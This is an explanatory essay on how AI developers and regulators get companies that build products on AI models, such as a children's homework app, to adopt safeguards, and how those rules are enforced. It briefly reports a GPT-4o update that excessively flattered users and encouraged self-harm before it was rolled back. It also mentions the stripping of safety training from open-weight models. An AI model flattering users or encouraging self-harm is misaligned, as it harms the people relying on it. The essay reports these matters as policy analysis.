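# How AI developers and regulators get companies that build on AI models to meet safety requirements

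## Who sets safety conditions for AI products, and how

Most AI products run on a model that another company trained. A fairly small number of firms, called model developers, train large models and offer them to other businesses. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A far larger number of firms, called deployers, use those models to build products such as tutoring apps, customer-service agents and companion chatbots, which they sell to the public. Model developers and regulators may want these products to have safeguards. The deployer may well prefer to do without them, because they require engineering time and staff, and sometimes drive away customers who give up at the sign-up screen.

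Developers and regulators can write safety rules alone and leave deployers to accept or reject them, or they can work out the rules with deployers. Evidence is needed to determine which approach produces safeguards that work. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing who controls what along the supply chain and what counts as a working safeguard.

### The supply chain of a homework helper

A small company might offer an app that helps children aged ten to fifteen with their homework. A pupil types in a question and the app explains the answer step by step. The company uses Anthropic's model, Claude, rather than training its own. It pays for access through Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that offers models from many developers. The app connects to Claude through an API, a channel that lets one program send requests to another.

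Anthropic restricts its own consumer chatbot to adults but lets other companies build products for minors if they add safety features and disclose that the product uses AI. It gave tutoring and test preparation as its reasons for allowing this.

No one in the chain from developer to user has all the information about an AI product. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' limitations and usual failures but not how customers will use the models. Deployers adapt the models to the settings where harm happens, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Users know best what they want from the product but may not know about flaws that developers or deployers have found.

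Selling a model through a cloud reseller also separates the firm that writes the rules from the firm that could read customers' traffic. Under the terms collected in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude there, and the homework company agrees to Anthropic's rules. But AWS runs each developer's model in accounts that the developer cannot enter, so Anthropic has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts. On Google Cloud, Anthropic's terms likewise govern the use of Claude, and Google monitors whether customers keep to them.

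Only the deployer can apply some safeguards, and age checks are the clearest example. A request reaches the model as text under the homework company's account, and nothing in it establishes whether a ten-year-old or a teacher typed it. The company controls the sign-up screen, where it can ask for a user's age. Anthropic's guidelines for organisations serving minors and OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* therefore both assign age checks to the deployer, though OpenAI does so only where the law or the use case calls for them.

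The deployer also writes the system prompt, the instructions that the app sends with each request. In it, the deployer can instruct the model to explain the method, not to write the essay, and to steer a distressed child towards an adult. Anthropic may offer a child-safety prompt, but the homework company has to add it. Anthropic also warns that such measures are not infallible.

Companies that build on AI models are also responsible for human review. Anthropic's terms leave it to the customer to decide where a person should check the model's answers before anyone relies on them. OpenAI asks for an escalation path for high-risk conversations, which in practice means a named staff member who reads them and knows whom to call. Complaints go to the company whose name is on the app. Only that company can match a complaint to a conversation, fix the instructions and report the problem upstream.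 The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns this reporting to downstream firms.

Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* tells customers that they are best placed to deal with the risks because they control the product's design, user base and content flows. OpenAI has written much the same. This is true, but it also suits the companies to say it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto users who lacked the practical control to do it. Some safeguards also work better inside the model. For example, training the model not to produce prohibited content is more reliable than relying on overlapping filters in many separate apps. The *Standards Profile* sensibly assigns each task to whoever has the information and capability to do it, or has substantially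 more of them than the others. By that test, the homework company would check users' ages and Anthropic would train the model to refuse.

A regulator has to choose which companies in the AI supply chain to place duties on. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three options: duties on downstream firms, duties on model developers to limit what happens downstream, and no new regulation beyond voluntary guidance or clarification of existing liability law. The paper covers only firms that modify a model, but much of the trade-off also applies to firms that use one unmodified. Downstream firms are so numerous and varied that one set of duties will suit few of them. Model developers are easier to find and better funded, but they cannot foresee every use, and pressure on them may lead them to restrict harmless ones. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung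 expect that some regulation of model developers will be necessary.

### Models behind an API and models anyone can download

How much a developer can demand depends on where the model runs. With API access, the model stays on the developer's or the cloud company's servers. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), this lets the developer check who its customers are and what they plan to build, watch for misuse, and enforce its usage policy, the list of forbidden uses and required safeguards that its contract makes binding. The developer can also repair or withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model after outside evaluation found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

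An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to run. OpenAI also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Casper and colleagues counted over three million downloads a month. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but the copies already downloaded would have kept running.

Suppose the homework company downloads such a model. If the developer supplied a content filter with it, the company can leave the filter out. It can also weaken the safeguards inside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how malicious actors retrain open-weight models to undo their safety training. Casper and colleagues cite research in which harmless retraining also brought out harmful behaviour, so a company that retrained its model on maths textbooks might damage the safeguards without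 noticing.

The developer would probably never find out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes partial substitutes for monitoring: hidden marks that let someone trace a modified model to its source, checks on modified versions that people post publicly, and guesses based on the abuse that developers see on comparable hosted models. Because none of these fully replaces monitoring, the developer has to rely on the legal terms of the licence attached to the download.

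Open-weight models sold through a cloud service are a middle case. For example, AWS sells access on Bedrock to Qwen models, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. AWS can cut off a customer who misuses Qwen, but the customer can then run the same weights somewhere else.

### What EU law means by "provider" and "deployer"

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses "deployer" for a different party. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online copy of that part of the Act, defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a model becomes part of a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The homework company does this, so under EU law it is a provider, specifically a "downstream provider", which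 is a firm that integrates a model into its own system.

Under the Act, a deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. A school that buys the homework helper for its pupils is therefore a deployer, but a child who uses it at home is not. Deployers and providers have different duties. Since 2 August 2026, for example, the provider of a chatbot has been responsible for letting people know that they are talking to a machine.

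From here on, "deployer" means a company that builds or runs a product on a model it did not train, as in the opening paragraph. This includes the homework company. The narrower meaning applies only in discussion of the Act itself.

### From imposed conditions to joint negotiation

Rules for deployers come about in different ways, and a useful test is to ask what happens when the deployer says no.

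A rule is an imposed condition if the rule-maker sets it alone and a deployer that refuses it loses access to the model or the market. Anthropic's standard terms are an example. Anthropic may change them by posting a new version, which takes effect after 30 days, and a customer who dislikes the new version can stop using the service.

In a consultation, the rule-maker asks the people and companies its rules will bind for their views and then decides alone. They can object on the record but cannot block the decision. The European Commission consulted stakeholders throughout 2025 about difficulties with the AI Act and then drafted its own amendments.

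In a joint negotiation, neither side can set a rule without the other's agreement. The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, supervised schemes in which firms develop and test new systems, are a small example. Each firm works under a sandbox plan, which the Act defines as a document "agreed between the participating provider and the competent authority".

A single contract can allow both unilateral and negotiated changes. The Anthropic terms that allow changes by posting also require both parties to sign any other amendment. A hospital chain with a large budget may get such an amendment. The homework company probably won't, and a formal right to refuse is of little use to a firm with no other supplier. Negotiated rules may also be laxer. Klyman points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that companies in restricted industries may obtain permissive private contracts while regulators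 and the public still believe the published policy applies to everyone.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

Whether a rule was negotiated or imposed is a separate question from what happens to a company that breaks it, although people often talk as if negotiated rules were soft and imposed rules hard.

Breaking a negotiated rule can bring heavy penalties. Suppose the homework company persuaded Anthropic to sign an amendment about human review. The rest of the contract would still apply unless the amendment changed it. Anthropic could suspend the company for violating the usage policy, and if the violation led an outsider to sue Anthropic, the company would have to cover the costs. The contract generally caps liability at twelve months of fees, but that cap does not apply to these costs.

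An imposed rule can go unenforced. Klyman reports that in 2023 all ten leading developers in a Stanford survey published what their models could and could not be used for, and three disclosed how they enforced those policies. The other seven may have enforced theirs without saying how, and the figures are three years old. The evidence is clearer for open-weight licences. Many contain use restrictions, but at the time of Klyman's analysis nobody had tested in law whether developers could enforce one widespread family of them, the Responsible AI Licenses, and few people were employed to try.

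Two studies of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, suggest that restrictive licence terms are often lost as models are passed on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 140,000 public software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, the project replaced restrictive licence terms with permissive ones. Licences written for AI models, with restrictions on use, stayed in the same category in only 0.4% of cases. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found the same shift as people modified and shared models, which its authors interpret as a sign that market and behavioural pressures outweigh the fear of legal action. Klyman is a little more hopeful, arguing that most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even if nobody enforces it.

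Mixing up the two questions can make a comparison misleading. If firms under a negotiated code behave better than firms under an imposed rule, but the code came with yearly inspections and the rule with none, the inspections may explain the whole difference.

### What counts as reliable compliance

Compliance is reliable when the required safeguard is in place and works most of the time, in most firms, even when nobody is checking. Correct paperwork doesn't guarantee this. The homework company can accept Anthropic's terms and state on its website, as Anthropic requires, that it complies with children's privacy law, yet use an age check that any child can pass by entering 1990 as their birth year. A safeguard can also work where the paperwork is missing, and a project that dropped the licence text may have an excellent filter. The licence figures of Jewitt and colleagues cover only paperwork,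 so they don't show which projects have working filters.

Counting violations is an obvious but poor way to measure compliance, because the number on record depends on how many are detected as well as how many occur. Suppose one company commits 100 breaches a month and its monitoring catches 5% of them, while another commits 20 and catches half. The second company would have 10 breaches on record and the first only 5, even though the second committed one fifth as many.

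The detected share does vary in practice, though perhaps not by these amounts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to two recent Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what automated classifiers have flagged. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only flagged traffic, and OpenAI's open-weight models are exempt. Some customers can have none of their data stored. On Google Cloud, customers with one type of master contract are by default exempt from prompt logging for abuse monitoring, at least for models outside Google's "frontier" class. The homework company could therefore end up with a worse record just by moving from an older Claude model to Fable 5.

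Trends over time have the same weakness. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described the monitoring as fully automated, with no human review. If recorded violations rose after AWS allowed staff to read flagged conversations, the human review could explain the rise. A flagged conversation is also not necessarily a violation, because a classifier may well flag a pupil's question about a massacre in a history lesson.

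Counting recorded violations can even penalise careful companies. Anthropic may require an organisation serving minors to add safeguards if its violation rate is high, and may eventually suspend its account. A deployer that searches its own logs and reports the violations it finds adds to the evidence against itself. Another that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can have no safeguards and still have no recorded violations, because no one else is monitoring it. Telling these companies apart requires testing their products directly and in the same way, including products that have never drawn a complaint.

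## What model developers require of business customers and how they enforce it

OpenAI has changed its usage policies at least once a year since 2021, and in October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published new versions. Anthropic's version applies from 12 November, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic bans sustained abuse of Claude AI models*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are dated 21 October and apply from 20 November. A company building on either developer's models had only weeks to adapt its product or find another supplier.

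Developers impose both policies, though customers may have some influence on them. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) listed user feedback among the reasons for an earlier revision, along with product changes, new regulation and enforcement priorities. Anthropic alone decided how to use that feedback.

Klyman compared thirty developers' policies in 2024 and found that Google had one policy for all its models, while Meta wrote its restrictions into a custom licence for its downloadable Llama models.

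### Forbidden uses

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's equivalent forbid many of the same uses, including weapons development, malware, fraud, the sexual exploitation of children and the promotion of suicide or eating disorders. Few legitimate businesses lose anything by agreeing to these bans.

The differences between developers' rules matter to firms whose products one developer might ban and another allow. Anthropic bans all sexually explicit content, including erotic chats, so a companion app for adults cannot offer them on Claude. OpenAI bans sexual violence, intimate content made without consent and sexual material involving minors, but its list has no blanket ban on explicit content. OpenAI also bans real-money gambling, which Anthropic's list doesn't mention.

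Developers' rules on political uses can change quickly. In 2024, Klyman found that OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly prohibited political campaigning or lobbying, while Google and Meta did not. OpenAI still prohibits it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, Anthropic's October revision dropped its blanket ban on personalised campaign targeting but kept the ban on deceptive targeting. A firm that sells non-deceptive canvassing software can now probably build it on Claude, though not on OpenAI's models. A developer's conditions are weaker than a law in this respect, because a company that dislikes them can look for another supplier with different conditions.

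The ban on cheating may cost the homework company more revenue than any other prohibition, because an app that wrote whole essays for pupils to hand in would probably attract more pupils than one that explained the method. OpenAI forbids using its services for academic dishonesty, and Anthropic forbids submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution.

Both developers also restrict the use of their models' output to train other models. Suppose the homework company wants to switch to its own small model and uses an OpenAI model to score the small model's answers during training. OpenAI prohibits this if the new model is meant to replace an OpenAI one, unless the customer's contract expressly allows it. OpenAI says it has this rule because such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That concern is real, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors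 and makes it harder for customers to leave.

### Human review, disclosure and children

Anthropic's most demanding rules concern what it calls high-risk recommendations. These are advice or decisions about a particular person in any of eleven areas, including law, medicine, credit, hiring, housing and education. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The customer must also tell the person concerned that AI helped produce the recommendation.

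Most of these duties don't apply to the homework company, because explaining a subject counts as educational content. If it also marked entrance exams, a qualified person would have to review the marks, except on multiple-choice papers. Anthropic also waives the review for some decisions that are entirely in favour of the person affected. For example, where the law allows it, an insurer can let Claude approve a claim in full, but a person must review any reduced payment.

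In the 2025 update, Anthropic limited these duties to output that consumers see, but they now apply to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation, including an employer that screens job applicants internally.

OpenAI bans automating high-stakes actions without human review in a similar set of areas. It also bans tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but doesn't define "appropriate". Anthropic's wording is more precise, but neither developer can easily see whether a customer complies, because the traffic to the model is the same whether a reviewer reads each recommendation or approves two hundred an hour without reading them.

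Compliance with Anthropic's rules for machinery is easier to check. If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also enforce its own limits on things like speed and force, whatever the model's output. An inspector could test both requirements without knowing anything about the model.

Consumer chatbots built on Claude must disclose that they are AI, at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Anthropic also requires products for minors to comply with its separate guidelines for organisations serving minors, which include the age checks described earlier. For these products, OpenAI mostly lists harms they must not cause, such as exposing minors to graphic material, promoting unhealthy dieting to them or encouraging dangerous challenges. That approach lets business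 customers choose their safeguards, but a breach may only be noticed after a child has seen the material.

### Responsibility for users and passing rules on

A deployer is responsible for what its users do as well as what its own staff do. The May 2025 edition of OpenAI's Services Agreement made a customer responsible for everything that happened under its account, including what people did through its app. The customer could not let users break OpenAI's policies, or let minors use the service without a parent's or guardian's consent. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, records a newer edition that took effect on 1 January 2026, so some details may have changed.

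The 2025 contract also required customers to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brought a claim related to their application, even if they had broken no rule. This gives customers a reason to add safeguards not listed in any policy, at least if they have enough money to be worth suing.

OpenAI also rewards customers for using its safety features. Under its *Service terms* (2026), it protects API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer or its users disabled, ignored or failed to use the relevant filters and safety features. The incentive is narrow because the protection covers only intellectual property claims, so it would not help a company whose chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm.

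Some rules also cover the business customer's own users. A customer that uses OpenAI's tool for creating synthetic voices must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and must require its users to do the same. Anthropic applies its whole policy directly to the end users of any product that integrates Claude. A twelve-year-old using the homework app is therefore subject to Anthropic's policy. She is very unlikely to have read it, so in practice the homework company has to make her follow it.

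### From sign-up to suspension

OpenAI used to review products before developers could launch them. The changelog in its policy lists case-by-case requirements in 2021 and a process called App Review in March 2022. In October 2022, OpenAI let developers launch without waiting for approval as long as they followed its policies. Two weeks later, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring.

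This moved most enforcement from before launch to after it. Under the 2025 contract, a company could accept the terms by clicking "I agree" or by using the service, and it had to keep its account information accurate. OpenAI still requires advance approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. An app that only uses a model to power its features does not count as an intermediary, so the homework company needs no approval on that ground. Anthropic screens customers by location and ownership. Business Today reported that some companies owned or controlled from unsupported regions cannot use Claude, wherever they are based.

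Once a company has access, the model itself is the first safeguard its users encounter. Technical reports cited by Klyman show how developers train their policies into their models. OpenAI reduced the amount of policy-violating material in GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse requests for illicit advice. Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid risks that closely match the uses its licence forbids. These measures affect all customers, whether or not they have read the policy.

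Anthropic also runs real-time safeguards that can block an answer. It tells customers that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. For example, a homework helper might trigger one when pupils ask about explosives for a chemistry lesson. The October revision bans sustained and needless cruelty towards Claude, and Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that Anthropic will enforce this mainly by letting Claude end the conversation.

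Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors for violations, except on Amazon's Bedrock service, where AWS does the monitoring. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states in its policy how many automated flags it takes before a person reads a conversation, or how many violations before the customer is told, though a company would want to know both to judge its own risk.

Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation before it can warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or end its access. It doesn't promise to begin with the mildest penalty. An automated comparison by ConductAtlas found that the October revision added warnings to the list of penalties. A warning suits a company that made an honest mistake, such as removing the notice that users are talking to AI when it updated a prompt.

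Under OpenAI's 2025 contract, if one of a customer's users broke the rules, OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and could suspend it itself if the customer was slow. This works less well for a product with its own sign-up system. Only the homework company can close a pupil's account on its app, so if it refuses, OpenAI can act only against the company.

OpenAI could limit or suspend the whole service if the customer itself violated the agreement. It had to make reasonable efforts to give notice first, but could act without notice where reasonably necessary. After verifying that the customer had fixed the problem, it had to make reasonable efforts to help restore access promptly. Either side could end the contract for a serious breach, but had to give written notice and allow thirty days to fix the breach.

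A suspended customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal. Under the 2025 contract, unresolved disputes went to informal talks, which could take sixty days, and then to binding arbitration. A company whose only product depends on the model may not survive that long without it, so the threat of suspension is probably stronger than the formal procedure suggests.

### What developers disclose about enforcement

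It is hard to tell how often developers take these steps against business customers. The 2023 survey of ten developers that Klyman draws on found that only two gave users any justification when they enforced a policy. The current OpenAI and Anthropic policies list possible penalties but give no figures for warnings, suspensions or successful appeals.

The total number of closed accounts would not be very informative. It would rise by a thousand if a developer closed a thousand spam accounts opened by one person, but would not change if the developer persuaded a medical software firm to restore human review without cutting off its access. Developers would provide more useful information by counting business customers and consumers separately and reporting what they found and whether the customer fixed it.

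The law puts little pressure on developers to improve enforcement. According to Klyman, the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on their models, but does not require them to enforce those policies. China's interim rules on generative AI, adopted in July 2023, go further by requiring providers to act against users who break the law, with measures ranging from warnings to ending the service.

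### Looser safeguards for vetted customers

Safeguards that apply to everyone also block some people with good reasons for their requests. Suppose a bank hires a security firm to try to break into the bank's systems. The firm will ask Claude many of the questions a criminal would ask. Anthropic's policy permits this work because the bank has authorised it, but a filter that checks only the questions cannot detect that authorisation.

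Security firms can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic may give those that meet the eligibility criteria access with adjusted safeguards. A similar programme covers the life sciences. The rules stay the same, so a verified firm that attacks a system without the owner's permission still breaches them.

This arrangement is known as tiered access. The developer learns who the customer is and why it needs the help, which an ordinary sign-up may not reveal. The customer gets a more useful model and has more to lose by misbehaving. But a good record among verified firms would not prove that verification made them careful, because firms willing to apply and able to pass may well have been more careful to begin with.

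Under its policy, OpenAI can go further and grant a partner an exception for a prohibited use that benefits society. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. The exception covers only that partner and that use, and may come with written terms. Although OpenAI makes the decision, partners have some room to bargain, whereas a programme with fixed criteria leaves them very little.

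### Which terms large customers can change

Governments have the best-documented special terms. Anthropic may tailor its use restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal powers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. OpenAI's 2024 terms for US government buyers bound them to the policies in force when the agreement took effect, so later revisions would presumably not have applied to them automatically. This is a considerable advantage because the policies change often.

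Developers often put use restrictions in their private contracts with cloud companies and other distributors, but Klyman found it unclear how much those contracts change the published policies. A large company can therefore have different obligations from a small competitor without the competitor knowing.

A small customer on OpenAI's standard contract has little protection against changes. Under the 2025 edition, OpenAI needed the customer's written agreement to materially reduce one protection, its promise to cover certain legal claims. If OpenAI made the service materially worse or less secure, the customer's remedy was to leave, and it had five business days to notify OpenAI.

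People who build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, have even less protection. OpenAI may remove a GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice. This lets OpenAI enforce its rules quickly, but it gives builders little reason to invest in expensive safeguards, because even a careful builder can lose a GPT without warning.

### Why the same conditions are weaker on open-weight models

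Almost everything described so far depends on the developer's ability to cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model can rely only on the documents that accompany the download, and most downloads come with no usage policy.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the licences and model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. A model card is the page that describes a model and its limitations. Almost every model had a card, and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 106 (21.2%) had a card that referred to a usage policy.

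The figure doesn't count Alibaba's published usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Chae and colleagues left the policy out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would have raised the figure to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right for this purpose, since a company could read everything supplied with the download and still not learn that the policy exists.

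Among the top 500 models, the number of downloads had essentially no relationship with how much information a model card contained about safety and governance. The developer mattered much more. Meta includes its restrictions in the Llama licence, and Google publishes a separate policy for its open-weight Gemma models and refers to it in their model cards.

A policy may not bind a company even if the company has read it. According to Chae and colleagues, 61.4% of the models use permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. These give anyone broad rights to use, change and share the model, so a separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with the licence, which may override it. US courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, unless the user had proper notice of them. Open-source licences also rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects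 model weights.

*Current Model Cards*, a position paper, calls for developers to adopt licences that are written for open-weight models and include the usage policy. This would solve the problem of notice and probably some of the legal problems, but developers would often still have no practical way to see or stop misuse on someone else's servers.

Removing a model from the internet is also difficult once others have copied it. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. It used an AI model to sort the results and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies compressed to run on ordinary computers, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

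If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies remain, often in other people's accounts, in different file formats, and on other services such as Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally. 10a Labs found that three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so acting against a few such accounts might slow the spread of new ones. One of the three, with 11% of the total, has since disappeared from Hugging Face.

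10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that integrated, recommended or defaulted to a model without its safety training. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. 10a Labs searched specifically for such applications, so the number doesn't show what share of all AI products they represent. It does show that a deployer who finds a developer's safeguards inconvenient can get a model that lacks them without being asked to agree to anything.

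## Why taking part in rule-making might raise or lower compliance

Money partly determines whether a deployer keeps a safeguard it would rather drop. Under economists' deterrence model, a firm complies if the safeguard costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by what the firm would lose if caught. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, examined how authorities can increase this expected loss by spending more on catching offenders or by raising the penalty.

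As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer requires the homework company to keep trained staff on call to read conversations in which a child seems distressed. This costs $40,000 a year, and losing access to the model would cost the company $300,000. If the chance of detection is 5% a year, the expected loss is $15,000, so the company saves money by violating the rule. At 15%, the expected loss is $45,000, so compliance is cheaper. The expected loss equals the cost of compliance when the chance of detection is about 13%.

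Now suppose a suspended company can return under a new account, so that suspension costs it only $50,000. At 15% detection, the expected loss falls to $7,500 and the company violates again. The chance of detection would have to reach 80% before violating stopped being profitable. Checking who is behind each new account might therefore increase compliance more than getting better at detecting violations.

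*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same test to Indian data-protection law, also with illustrative figures. Compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, and a sanctioned breach costs it 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. Complying is therefore cheaper once the yearly chance of a sanctioned breach exceeds about 3%. On these figures, the fines are already large enough, and the weak point is the regulator's capacity to detect breaches. That may be right for big companies, but a start-up can't lose more than it has, so raising the penalty above that amount doesn't deter it further.

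The deterrence model does not easily explain why firms comply with US Environmental Protection Agency rules a significant part of the time. The agency rarely pursues the violators it finds, and the penalties are small compared with the cost of compliance. *Regulatory dealing* tries to explain why firms comply anyway. Some evidence also suggests that penalties matter less than detection. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, found partial support for the effect of likely detection on nursing homes' compliance, but none for the likelihood or severity of sanctions.

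Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule because it was the law, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as they expected the authorities to catch the 5% (quoted in Michael 1996, *Cooperative Implementation of Federal Regulations*). These figures are one administrator's impressions, but if they are roughly right, most firms are willing to comply under the right conditions, and a say in the rules might be one of them.

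### How participation could raise compliance

Firms often know cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes a California manufacturer that persuaded its local air pollution agency to let it switch to a thicker oil instead of installing the scrubber the law required. The switch cut hydrocarbon emissions more than the scrubber would have and saved the company millions of dollars. A general standard is designed for an average plant, which may not match any real one, and the officials who write it know less about each plant than its managers do.

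Suppose the developer in the invented example consults deployers before it fixes its rule, and they propose that the app connect a distressed child directly to an existing helpline and that staff read the conversation the next morning. If this protects children equally well and costs $12,000, the homework company will comply even at 5% detection, because its expected loss from not complying is still $15,000. The break-even detection rate falls from about 13% to 4%.

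The cheaper safeguard doesn't solve the problem of new accounts. A company that stands to lose only $50,000 would spend $12,000 only if it faced at least a 24% chance of detection.

This benefit comes from the information deployers provide, so the developer can get it by consulting them, without giving them a veto. But the developer still has to judge whether the cheaper safeguard is as good, and the deployers advising it save money if it accepts the safeguard.

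Participation may also help firms understand the rules. An OECD paper on compliance failure treats not understanding the law as a separate problem from disbelief in it, unfair procedures, cost and weak enforcement. Misunderstanding is a particular risk when a rule states a goal and leaves the method open. Michael's example is a rule against exceeding a reasonable speed, with no number given. OpenAI's requirement for "appropriate" involvement by a licensed professional is similar, and a company that had argued over the wording would have a better idea of what OpenAI meant.

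Michael argues that regulators can leave firms to interpret and apply such rules only if the firms are competent to choose the method and gain something that offsets the extra cost. The firms must also report on their own compliance, while the agency monitors them and keeps some traditional enforcement in reserve.

A third argument concerns procedural justice, which is people's sense of whether an authority makes decisions fairly and treats them fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues divide it into voice, neutrality, trust and respect in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*. In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, Tyler argues that deterrence is expensive and achieves little, and that authorities do better by appealing to people's values so that they comply willingly. In work on policing, Tyler and colleagues (2015) list a chance to help design policies as one of the things that make the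 police seem legitimate.

Procedural justice may not affect companies the way it affects people stopped by the police. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues tested the theory on corporate wrongdoing, using a survey with varied scenarios. They found that procedural justice and legitimacy mattered only when managers had direct contact with regulators. This is discouraging for AI products, because many deployers may never speak to anyone at the company whose model they use.

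The arguments from understanding and fairness also apply mainly to the companies that take part. If twenty companies negotiate a rule that binds twenty thousand, nearly all of the twenty thousand will see it much like an imposed rule. But a cheaper safeguard helps every company that has to pay for it.

### How participation could reduce protection

Companies that help write a rule have a reason to ask for a weaker one. Scholz points out that firms acting together can offer to meet a lower standard in return for gentler enforcement. The agency gains by accepting if its only alternative is to fight all of them. He thinks this is most likely when an isolated agency that regulates a single industry faces well-organised firms.

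Large firms can also dominate the talks, since they can spare lawyers and engineers for months of meetings. They may want a weak rule, but they may also accept a strict one. A company with ten million users could easily afford round-the-clock reviewers, while the same requirement could drive the homework company out of business. A negotiated rule may therefore be too lax to protect the public or too expensive for firms that weren't in the room.

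A high compliance rate can make a weak rule look successful. If companies negotiate a rule that removes 30% of a risk wherever they follow it, and 90% of them do, the total risk falls by 27%. An imposed rule that removes 80% of the risk would reduce the total by 40% even if half the companies ignored it. The negotiated rule would do better only if compliance with the imposed one fell below about a third.

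This calculation assumes that all the companies are equally risky. If the half that ignored the strict rule accounted for 70% of the risk, that rule would remove only 24% of the total. The weak rule might then remove more, although the companies that ignored it would probably be risky too. Comparing the two rules requires knowing which companies comply as well as how many.

Negotiating a rule also delays protection. Suppose a rule that cuts the total risk by 40% could start today, while a negotiated one that cuts it by 50% would take a year to agree. The negotiated rule would not make up for the protection lost during the talks until the end of the fifth year. Developers revise their policies so often that a rule might not last that long. A developer can avoid most of this loss by imposing a temporary rule during the talks, which also gives deployers a reason to finish them.

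### Scholz's repeated game

The discussion so far has covered one decision about one rule, but a regulator and a firm deal with each other repeatedly, and each can respond to what the other did last time. Scholz models this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other, but both do badly if both try it. His figures, partly inspired by two pollution cases in California, give the firm's yearly costs and the pollution removed.

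| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, however the agency enforces, and the agency removes 25 more tons by enforcing strictly, whether or not the firm complies. If they meet only once, they therefore end up in a legal battle that costs the firm $3 million and removes 75 tons. Both would have preferred flexible enforcement and compliance, which would have cost the firm $2 million and removed 100 tons.

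The agency can get that better result with a strategy called tit-for-tat, in which it starts out flexible, enforces strictly after the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. A firm that keeps evading saves $1 million in the first year and then pays $1 million more than a compliant firm in every later year.

Whether this persuades the firm depends on how much a dollar next year is worth to it today, allowing for the chance that there will be no next year. With the payoffs in the table, the firm does better by complying if that dollar is worth more than 50 cents. Scholz puts the value at about 80 cents for an average industrial corporation, so tit-for-tat should work on all but the most hard-pressed firms.

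Many AI start-ups may be among the hard-pressed companies. If the homework company has a 50% chance of closing within the year, its 80 cents falls to 40, and evading the rules becomes profitable. A company that plans to change suppliers soon has the same reason to ignore its current developer's rules.

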